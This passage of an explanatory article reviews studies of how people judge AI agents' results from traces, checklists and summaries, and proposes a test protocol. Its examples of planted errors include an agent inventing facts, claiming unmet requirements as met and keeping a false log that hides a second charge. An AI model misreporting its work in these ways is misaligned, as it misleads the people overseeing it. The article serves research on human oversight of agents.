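| Confidence in wrong results accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence in correct results accepted (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary log to 77.1% with the checklist. Counts calculated from its other figures show that the whole gain came from two correct results that people rejected with the log but accepted with the checklist. They found no more errors with the checklist than with the log.

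The checklist also made people's confidence less useful for spotting errors. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong results they accepted than of the correct ones, so doubt was a reason to look again. With the checklist, they were about equally sure of both.

The green ticks on the checklists may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. They acknowledge that the ticks might have raised confidence.

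### What a study of 12 people can show

The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the time people took when they found an error, the calculation is:

```
difference in averages     229.6 − 270.8 = −41.2 seconds
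typical spread             61.7 seconds
small-sample correction    0.968

g = (−41.2 / 61.7) × 0.968 = −0.65
```

The minus sign means people were faster with the checklist. The 95% interval gives the range of true effects that reasonably fit the data.

| Outcome | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the user found an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
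| Confidence in wrong results accepted | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the checklist may not save any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but can't rule one out. The data on errors found are consistent with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

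The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent although each of the 12 people made several.

A larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), supports the concern about confidence. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed a defect when an automatic check failed, but they were often highly confident while overlooking defects that the checks had missed. Some who overlooked defects had made only generic checks, and others had misread the evidence of the defect.

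### Does a reasonable process mislead people?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that people see a sensible process and conclude that the result must be right. In the comparison of three views, half the participants gave this kind of reason for accepting a wrong result. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People also found the fewest errors with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

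The travel task shows why this reasoning fails. Searching for trains and flights, reading the fare rules and then buying a ticket looks like a sensible procedure even if the agent misread the refund deadline at s3.

Chatbot users seem to reason similarly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which users were confident despite low accuracy, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

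*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and repaying a credit card debt. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted each good plan, and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Editing didn't help people judge the plans better overall, and it lowered the average quality of the good plans from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

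Checking the agent's actions clearly improved the outcome in only one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With checking, the share of correct results rose from 3–6% to only 22–23%.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. That explanation fits the proposed mechanism, but people who trust any plan by default would have given the same answers, and the study had no implausible plans for comparison. One of the flaws was also easy to overlook. The plan put two actions in a single step, which this agent couldn't carry out.

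Another explanation is that people accept wrong results because checking takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. An AI system suggested one of four exits from a maze and was wrong 20% of the time.

Highlighting the suggested path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

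So explanations don't always persuade people to accept wrong results. But the mazes made errors unusually easy to catch, because every wrong path crossed a wall, so the explanation contained visible proof of the error. If an AI travel agent misreads a refund deadline, its trace won't highlight the mistake, and the reader has to open the rules and compare them with the report. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve decisions because they don't help people verify the answer.

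The two accounts are compatible, since a sensible process may be most persuasive when checking the details is slow. Neither fully explains the third Microsoft study, in which the checklist made evidence easier to reach but people still found no more errors. People may have relied on the ticks because that was even easier than checking, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement. A study could test the persuasive effect of the process directly by varying only how sensible it looks and keeping the result and the evidence the same.

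### Showing the process or the outcome

A good reason to show the process is that it often contains evidence of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because the output didn't show where in the code the faults were.

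The process can also reveal harm even when the result is correct, such as a second charge for the same ticket. And people need to see some of the process to understand the other information they are given. In the second Microsoft study, several participants felt lost when the specification separated facts from the steps that produced them.

The argument for showing the outcome is that it starts with what the user asked for. Someone who wants a refundable ticket can go straight to the refund terms without reading every step, whether there are six or 300. A list of assumptions can reveal choices that look unremarkable in a log, such as the agent taking "by 14:00" to mean arrival at the station. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other views gave an impression of confidence. The main weakness is that a list can be wrong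 or incomplete, and a requirement missing from it can't be marked as unmet.

It makes sense to list requirements and assumptions first and link each one to the saved page or confirmation, so that the reader sees the evidence before any verdict. A tick should appear only if a program has checked the requirement against the record, without relying on the agent's account. Payments and other actions with consequences need their own list, because the requirements may not mention them. This design still needs testing, because the most similar design tested so far did not help people find more errors.

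### A test protocol

1. **Prepare the runs.** Take eight finished tasks with correct results and make a second version of each with one planted error. Half the participants see the correct version of a task and half see the wrong one, so an easy task can't favour either display.
2. **Form two groups at random.** One group sees the request, the result and the trace. The other sees only the request and the result. Both can use a web browser.
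3. **Set a time limit.** Everyone gets five minutes per result, and the display closes when the time is up. Record how long each decision took.
4. **Ask for a judgement.** Participants accept or reject the result, rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and say what is wrong. A rejection for the wrong reason doesn't count as finding the error.
5. **Report all four measures.** Give the results for each kind of error as well as the total.

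Each person judges four correct and four wrong results, without knowing how many are wrong. The builder needs a third group to compare a new display with an ordinary log.

The planted errors should cover several kinds of fault. The first three below come from the causes of failure in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

| Kind of error | Example from the travel task | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
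| Invented fact | The report promises a free seat reservation that no page mentions | Missing from every saved page |
| Misread source | The rules allow refunds until two days before departure, but the report says one | The rules saved at s3 |
| Wrong decision | The agent buys the €95 flight, which is not refundable | The airline rules and the user's request |
| Omission | The agent never reads the airline's rules but calls the train the cheapest option that qualifies | The missing step s4 |
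| False log entry | The log shows one ticket, but the railway has issued two | The railway's list of bookings |

Omissions deserve particular attention because participants in *Critical or Compliant?* detected them least often. Both groups need access to the railway's list to catch the false log entry, since they can't detect the error from the log alone.

A pilot with a few people can show whether the errors are too easy or too hard to catch. In *ReTrace* (2025), which compared displays of models' reasoning, participants answered 16 or 17 of 18 questions correctly with every display. The questions were too easy to show whether one display helped people answer more accurately than another.

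The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose people find 50% of the errors without the trace, and the builder wants to know whether the trace raises this to 65%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm (the 1.96 below) and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size (the 0.84).

```
wrong results needed per group
    = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)²
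    ≈ 167

adjustment for four judgements per person
    = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

people per group = 167 × 1.6 / 4 ≈ 67
```

The test therefore needs 134 people. The adjustment is needed because a careful person tends to find more errors in every run, so four judgements from one person give less information than four from different people. The 0.2 is an assumption about how similar one person's judgements are, and the builder should check it in the pilot. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 55% would take more than 600 people per group.

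Some participants will drop out or fail attention checks. He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 people, recruited 347 and kept 248.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the agent, and the summaries should come from the system that will write them in practice. The Microsoft researchers wrote their summaries by hand, and automatically generated ones could contain additional mistakes.

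Even a well-run test may overstate how many errors people find in everyday use. Participants know their job is to judge results, and half the results are wrong. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. A builder can test for this by giving some participants a long series of correct results before the first planted error.
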